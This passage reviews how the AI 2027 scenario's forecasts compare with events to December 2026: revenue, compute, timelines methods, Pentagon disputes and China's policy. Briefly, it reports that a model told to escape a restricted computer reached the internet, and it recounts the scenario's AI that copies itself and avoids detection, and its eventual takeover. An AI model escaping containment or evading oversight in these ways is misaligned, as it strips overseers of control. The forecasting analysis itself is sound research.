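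If AI progress stalled, this trade-off would look much worse. A reader of Astral Codex Ten complained that the deal would then delay useful inventions for no reason. Alexander accepts that if AI produced only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, he would be "wrong about everything". The limits on capability would have little effect if no company could reach them, but countries would still have paused training and built data centres in exposed places to prevent something that wasn't about to happen.

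The deal could also make things worse if it failed. Suppose it has an even chance of lasting, and that the risk of disaster is 10% if it lasts and 90% if it breaks down, because the intelligence explosion would then be so fast. The overall risk would be 50%, so someone who agreed with Lifland that racing brings a 75% risk of a takeover should still sign, but someone who put that risk at 30% should not. Davidson is broadly sympathetic to the plan, but stresses that the danger of a faster explosion after a breakdown matters much more to people who are fairly optimistic about the race.

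### Starting with American companies

In the scenario, the agreement with China comes before serious regulation in the United States, but in August 2026 the authors wrote that it might be better to start with American companies and invite China to follow. One of their proposals would have companies use perhaps 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety work that outsiders can inspect, leaving 5% for everything else. Another would let companies automate AI research only with models at least nine months old.

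Kokotajlo made a similar case to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. He cited estimates that the leading laboratories use about half their compute for AI research, and suggested cutting this to around 10%. He expects slower American progress to slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less to copy. MIRI's treaty drafters were less hopeful about a pause by the United States alone.

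## How the forecasts compare with events up to December 2026

Nobody can grade *AI 2040* yet, because its deal begins in 2029. *AI 2027* makes dated claims about 2025 and 2026, and several people have compared them with events. Most of its claims about what AI can do came true, usually some months late. Its clearest miss was the forecast that China's government would merge the country's AI companies in the summer of 2026, which did not happen.

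### How people scored the claims

The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each numerical prediction, it estimated how fast the world had moved compared with the scenario. If an event predicted for ten months after publication actually takes 20, for example, the pace would be 50%. The group put the overall pace at about 65% and judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on schedule.

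A plain average of all 15 predictions gives 75%, but seven of them were about compute, which grew roughly as expected. To keep compute from dominating, the group averaged each category first and got between 58% and 66%. That seems fair, since the uncertain question is what AI can do with a given amount of compute.

In the story, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would arrive after 35 months, in March 2028.

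In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimated pace to between 70% and 90%. Some of the increase may come from a change in method, because the update dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included one of the worst misses. Those predictions put the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, at 85%, but the best model reached 74.5%. The AI Futures Project, which helped analyse a survey of other forecasters for Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, reports that they also overestimated this score, expecting 88% by the end of 2025 when the real figure was 81%. The surveyed forecasters underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by about half.

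Outsiders reached similar results. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that the predictions for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, about a month late. August was only four months after publication, so a one-month delay means events moved at 80% of the predicted pace, which is closer to 65% than the short delay suggests.

The most systematic independent check is *AI 2027 tracker* (2026), which covers 53 predictions. Its creator helps businesses adopt AI and has no connection with *AI 2027*'s authors. AI agents collect evidence every week, and the creator approves each change of status. In April 2026, 14 predictions were confirmed, three were ahead of schedule, ten were on track, four were behind, 13 were "emerging" and nine were too early to test.

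In total, 27 of the 53 predictions succeeded, or 27 of the 44 that were old enough to test. The score is hard to interpret because some of the 13 predictions labelled "emerging" are probably running late. The tracker's creator writes that most of the predictions about capability are late, but only four predictions are labelled "behind".

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) compares passages from the story with news from the following year, but gives no score. Its forecasters contributed to the original timelines forecast. The side-by-side comparison is good for noticing resemblances, but it makes misses easy to overlook.

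| Forecast in *AI 2027* | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025: AI agents impress in demonstrations, but few people use them | Broadly correct; coding agents were perhaps slightly more reliable than expected | AI Futures Project |
| Mid-2025: 85% on SWE-bench Verified | 74.5% | AI Futures Project |
| June 2025: the leading company is worth $500 billion | OpenAI reached this value in October | AI Futures Project |
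| Late 2025: the leading company earns $18 billion a year | OpenAI earned about $20 billion | AI Futures Project |
| Late 2025: other American companies are 3–9 months behind the leader | 0–2 months | AI Futures Project |
| Early 2026: AI makes algorithmic research 50% faster | Behind schedule at the time | AI Futures Project |
| Mid-2026: China begins to merge its AI research | No sign of it by August | AI Futures Project |
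| 2026: the leading company earns $35 billion | Anthropic earned about $33 billion in nine months | Fortune |
| 2026: $1 trillion of spending on AI compute worldwide | Compute growth was mostly on pace in early 2026 | AI Futures Project |
| Late 2026: the Pentagon quietly expands its contracts with the leading company | A contract in July 2025, then a public fight | FutureSearch |
| Late 2026: 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington | Not yet due at the last grading; surveys showed no rise in concern | AI Futures Project |

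### Revenue, compute and the speed of research

Revenue has exceeded its forecast more clearly than any other measure. Fortune reported in November 2026, from a securities filing, that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter. The growth rates it reported imply about $12 billion in the second quarter and under $5 billion in the first. Anthropic will therefore finish the year far above the $35 billion that OpenBrain earns in AI 2027. Its third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $68 billion a year, more than the $55 billion a year that the scenario's authors expected the leading company to reach by the end of 2026.

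Kokotajlo argued in the comments on a Second Thoughts blog review that revenue is important evidence because it reflects what AI can do in the real world. The reviewer agreed that the sums were enormous for such a young technology, but thought they were low for AIs that do so well on tests. The reviewer reasoned that customers would be paying far more if the scores meant what they seem to mean, so businesses must be finding AI hard to use. Revenue has kept growing since then, which supports Kokotajlo's view. But this growth only shows that customers find AI useful, and the later part of the scenario depends on AI that can replace researchers.

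Companies bought roughly as many chips as AI 2027 forecast, but apparently didn't use them for one enormous training run. In the scenario, OpenBrain is building data centres in late 2025 that can train a model with several hundred times the compute of GPT-4. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project thought that no company had trained a model with much more compute than GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025, but it was very unsure because companies reveal so little about training.

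How much AI speeds up AI research is the most important number in the story and the hardest to measure. The group's first grading gave this category a pace of only 17%, which the reviewer took to mean that AI was providing 17% of the expected help. Kokotajlo and Lifland explained that they had mainly lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. The help had grown roughly as fast as they expected since then, but their new estimate for the end of 2025 was only about the same as their old one for April.

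The evidence on this conflicts. In an experiment by the evaluator METR, experienced programmers took longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. A later METR study found that AI made programmers 4% to 20% faster, though METR thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that AI made them about four times as fast. Staff may well overestimate their own gains, and faster programming speeds up research as a whole by much less.

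The group says its forecast of public attention to AI has been its biggest mistake so far. It measured attention with a survey of how important Americans consider AI, which showed no increase. The group wonders whether this was a poor measure, since AI seems much more prominent than a year earlier.

### The Pentagon and a model kept from the public

In the story, the Defense Department quietly gives OpenBrain more work in late 2026, and the department's bureaucracy slows everything down. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to FutureSearch, but a public dispute followed. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label normally applied to companies with links to foreign adversaries, because it refused to go beyond certain limits. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its Claude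 models. A federal judge blocked the designation, calling it illegal retaliation for expressing disagreement. OpenAI accepted the terms that Anthropic had refused.

FutureSearch compares this with May 2027 in the story, when OpenBrain sidelines employees who sympathise with AI safety. In both cases, officials treat concern about safety as disloyalty, but the story has nothing like a public fight between the government and a leading AI company. The Pentagon also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic remove safety limits, whereas the Act's purpose in *AI 2027* is to move chips to the leading company. *AI 2027* was right that Washington would become more involved, but mostly wrong about how.

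The forecasts did better on hacking. In the story, Agent-1 becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to program. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser. The company said these skills came from general improvements in programming and reasoning. When researchers told the model to try to break out of a restricted computer, it gained access to the internet and emailed one of them. Anthropic at first gave only about 40 organisations access to the model.

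FutureSearch and the tracker's creator both compare Mythos to Agent-2, which OpenBrain does not release in January 2027. But Agent-2 can hack into servers, copy itself there and avoid detection, and FutureSearch did not think Mythos had reached that level. Anthropic was also less secretive than OpenBrain, since it published what Mythos could do.

### How the authors' dates moved

The authors' medians, already later than 2027 when *AI 2027* came out, moved further away during 2025 and then came back:

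| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 | During 2027 |

The milestones differ. An automated coder, slightly weaker than a superhuman coder, is an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers. A superhuman AI researcher is a more demanding milestone because it must also decide what to study, so the last row is a bigger change than the dates suggest.

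Kokotajlo attributed the delay in 2025 to better models of AI progress and to slightly slower progress than he had expected. Both men then brought their dates forward by about a year and a half in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). FutureSearch, the most cautious of the original forecasters, moved its date for a superhuman coder only from 2032 to 2031. It still expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and friction with the government to slow progress.

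### The time-horizon method

Until August 2026 the dates depended mostly on METR's measurements of "time horizons". METR gives AI models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and measures how long skilled people take on each one. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. The AI Futures Project often uses a stricter version, which requires success 80% of the time. *AI 2027* noted that time horizons had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months since. It extended the trend to the point where AI could do a programmer's whole job, and added time for the differences between test problems and real work.

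The forecast arrival of an automated coder depends heavily on the time horizon it needs and how quickly horizons double. Suppose, for illustration, that the 80% horizon is now one hour. If an automated coder needs a horizon of three working years of 2,000 hours each, and each doubling takes 5.5 months, it is 69 months away. If it needs only one working year and each doubling takes four months, it is 44 months away. Kokotajlo (2026) made both changes in April. He based the faster doubling on new measurements, but lowered the required horizon because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

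Critics in 2025 also objected to a setting in the original model that let each doubling of AI's time horizon take less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, an infinite number of doublings fit into 40 months. AI's starting ability then has surprisingly little effect on the forecast date. Cutting the starting horizon to a sixteenth adds four doublings, which would take 16 months at a constant four months each. If AI needed 11 doublings before the cut, the accelerating version adds only about four months. The critics had a good point, because a model that gives nearly the same date for a much weaker AI depends mainly on its assumption of acceleration.

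In July 2025 the group corrected its model, which pushed the median back by 1.5 years. In December it replaced a graph on the *AI 2027* website because the curve had not come from the model. The mistake had made the forecast look more aggressive than it was. By early 2026 time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of the model's actual central path, but only 0.66 times the pace of the original curve on the website. The model's forecast for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but Lifland had chosen 2030 to allow for errors he didn't know about.

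By August 2026 the AI Futures Project said the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, and people disagree about whether the doublings will speed up. The group now prefers to estimate how many times faster AI makes programmers. Kokotajlo guessed that AI already made them twice as fast, that the gain (the speed multiple minus one) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. On those guesses, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

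This method also has a weakness, because estimates of the present gain vary widely. The same calculation gives May 2027 with the fourfold speed-up from Anthropic's survey and a doubling time of 3.5 months, but 2030 with the 4% gain from METR's study and Kokotajlo's doubling time of five months.

METR reported on 20 November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, faster than either Kokotajlo or Lifland had assumed in April. The best public models could do tasks of up to 27 hours half the time. This growth is as fast as almost anyone predicted, but the tasks are still shorter than in the scenario. In a central path from the original model, AI can do 120-hour tasks (about three working weeks) 80% of the time by the end of 2026. Going from 27 hours to 120 takes a little over two doublings, or about eight months, and reaching the higher success rate would take longer. The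 comparison is rough because METR had switched to new and harder tasks, and companies may have better models in-house.

### The November 2026 update

On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

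Their main reason was a METR investigation of Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR combined many test results into one score and found that it had risen by about 29 points a year since October 2025, up from 15. That is 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), though other assumptions about how hard the tests were gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, but the public version of its report leaves out the evidence for this.

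METR then guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. A pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above normal, so AI alone would have raised the pace to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

The scenario's simpler formula gives a smaller lead. A pace of 1.7 corresponds to a progress multiplier of 2.4, since (2.4 + 1)/2 = 1.7. OpenBrain passes that multiplier around the end of 2026, which would put Anthropic only a month or two ahead.

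METR's uncertainty matters more than this difference. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, the low figure matches OpenBrain in early 2026 and the high figure matches it in March 2027, so Anthropic could be anywhere from about nine months behind the story to four months ahead. The 80% is a guess, and these estimates cover only one company.

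Lifland and colleagues tried several other methods. Extending the recent trend in how well AI chooses experiments gives the second half of 2027. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated give late 2027, and staff estimates of their own productivity give mid-2028. These results agree fairly well, but several use numbers from Anthropic or its employees, so they aren't independent.

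The group's main computer model gives the earliest date, February 2027, but only when the group discards the simulations that don't match METR's estimate. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, fewer than 4% of simulations matched. A forecast based on such unusual simulations deserves little confidence. In August, Kokotajlo had felt somewhat more confident because three methods gave nearly the same date for an automated coder, but the evidence still surprised him three months later.

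The time-horizon trend alone would not justify the new dates. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow from 27 hours to a working year in about 22 months, in the autumn of 2028. A superhuman researcher could arrive in 2027 only if the trend speeds up or if the required horizon is shorter than a working year. The METR investigation is a reason to expect the trend to speed up, because it suggests that AI is already making AI research faster.

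### Has China woken up?

In "China Wakes Up", the *AI 2027* chapter for mid-2026, the General Secretary overcomes a long distrust of software companies and starts to nationalise AI research. Companies immediately begin sharing their findings, and over the following year the best researchers join a group led by DeepCent. The group soon uses almost half of China's AI compute, and more than 80% of new chips go to the Centralized Development Zone (CDZ).

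The AI Futures Project wrote in August 2026 that, as far as it could tell, this had not happened, though it noted that its authors are not China experts. Its estimates of China's share of compute and its distance behind America still looked about right, so the mistake was about politics. Smuggling has also continued much as they described. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), Bloomberg reported in November that Nvidia's most powerful chips, which are banned from sale to China, were running in at least two data centres there.

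Beijing has made AI a priority, but has mostly pushed businesses to use it. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI development should focus strongly on applications. In August the State Council, China's cabinet, published an "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through industry, science, public services and daily life. It set adoption targets for AI agents and devices in key areas of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The Communist Party repeated the programme in its proposals for the five-year plan that began in 2026. None of these documents sets a date for superintelligence.

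China's compute policy has also been very different from the CDZ. Local governments built so many data centres that some stood partly empty, and Reuters reported in July 2025 that Beijing was planning a network to sell their spare capacity. China's leading laboratories still compete with one another. When American agencies complained about distillation in September 2026, they named six Chinese companies, each with its own models.

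Specialists disagreed about whether Beijing was racing to build human-level AI even before *AI 2027* came out. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build it, and one of the commission's members said that China was racing towards the same goal. The journalist Garrison Lovely looked for evidence of this and found nothing substantial. A ChinaTalk debate in April 2025 also reached a sceptical conclusion. DeepSeek had caused great excitement, but private companies were doing most of the work, and officials cared more about practical uses than about human-level AI.

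Some Chinese companies say they want superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named it as the company's goal in September 2025. His statement supports the view that there is a race, but only one between companies. In *AI 2027*, China can steal, defend and run the model weights because the state has taken charge, and Wu's statement isn't evidence that this has happened.

FutureSearch thought China was less likely to play a major role because it was absent from the news. That absence is good evidence against a project like the CDZ, since satellite images would show a huge new data centre at a nuclear plant and foreigners would notice if famous laboratories merged. It is weaker evidence against a secret order to share research or prepare a theft.

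The events in the chapter might also happen later than forecast. The story sets them in mid-2026, about 14 months after publication. At 75% of the story's pace, they would happen in about November 2026, and at 65%, in early 2027. But there is no strong reason to expect Chinese politics to keep pace with AI research. China's leaders may react to a single shock, such as an American model that frightens them, or decide that spreading AI through the economy is the better strategy.

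### How Chinese readers met the scenario

Chinese readers could open the *AI 2027* website without bypassing censorship, although the scenario describes a coup against their government. Many of the Chinese articles about it left out the politics. Researchers collected nine Chinese-language pieces, almost all from the first few days after publication, and four of them barely mentioned the race with America.

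The most prominent was an article by the technology outlet 新智元 (Xinzhiyuan), which also appeared on the news sites Sina Finance and The Paper. Its summary of the timeline omitted "China Wakes Up" and the theft of Agent-2. Someone uploaded the first four parts of a long interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander to the video site Bilibili, but these parts end before the discussion of China. A Tencent News post kept the line about China waking up and joked that China had surely woken up ahead of schedule.

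Smaller outlets often wrote more openly. One blogger covered the theft, the merger of Chinese companies and the Chinese AI's betrayal, but used the nickname "East Big" for China. Another described the whole plot, including Taiwan, but labelled it science fiction. The liveliest discussion was on the question-and-answer site Zhihu, where the thread drew about 155,000 views. Many commenters complained of bias against China, and some suspected that the authors wanted to influence American policy.

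The omissions probably came from cautious writers and editors rather than an official order, though outsiders can't tell. Apart from the Zhihu thread, the individual posts with known figures reached very few people, which may be why the censors ignored them. The researchers suggested watching for change, because Beijing might block foreign forecasts and promote its own official line if it came to see advanced AI as a matter of national security. Nine pieces from one week in 2025 are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe. Xinzhiyuan, at least, was still following the authors in November 2026, when it wrote the article about their new dates.

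### The part nobody has tested

Nearly all the successful predictions extend trends in AI products, hacking skills, revenue and compute to the end of 2026. The theft of Agent-2, the plans for air strikes, the committee's vote, the treaties and the AI takeover are all predicted for after 2026. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) still lists an AI-led theft of a closed model's complete weights as an open forecast.

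One reader of Second Thoughts complained that *AI 2027* is two stories. In the first, AI improves at a familiar rate until early 2027, and in the second, it suddenly takes over most office work. Getting the first right doesn't prove the second. The reviewer similarly argued that people who expect an intelligence explosion and people who expect slow, complicated change mostly agree about the years before AI reaches a human level.

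The record might then be only weak evidence for the explosive view over its rival. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone gives the explosive view a 30% chance, and a record this good is 80% likely if that view is right and 60% likely if the rival view is right. The record should then raise their estimate only to about 36%.

Lifland objected that if people looked carefully, they could find plenty of evidence to distinguish the two views before AI reaches human level. METR's estimate for Anthropic is evidence of this kind, because the explosive view predicts that AI will make a large and growing contribution to AI research. The estimate is much more informative than another correct revenue forecast, though less certain.

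Even strong evidence of an intelligence explosion would be little help in predicting how governments would behave during one. Among the predictions whose dates have passed, the political ones have been less accurate than the technical ones. Washington started a dispute with a leading AI company, and Beijing concentrated on putting AI to use. The two countries began talks on AI before any known theft of model weights, whereas in the story China first asks for talks six months after a theft.
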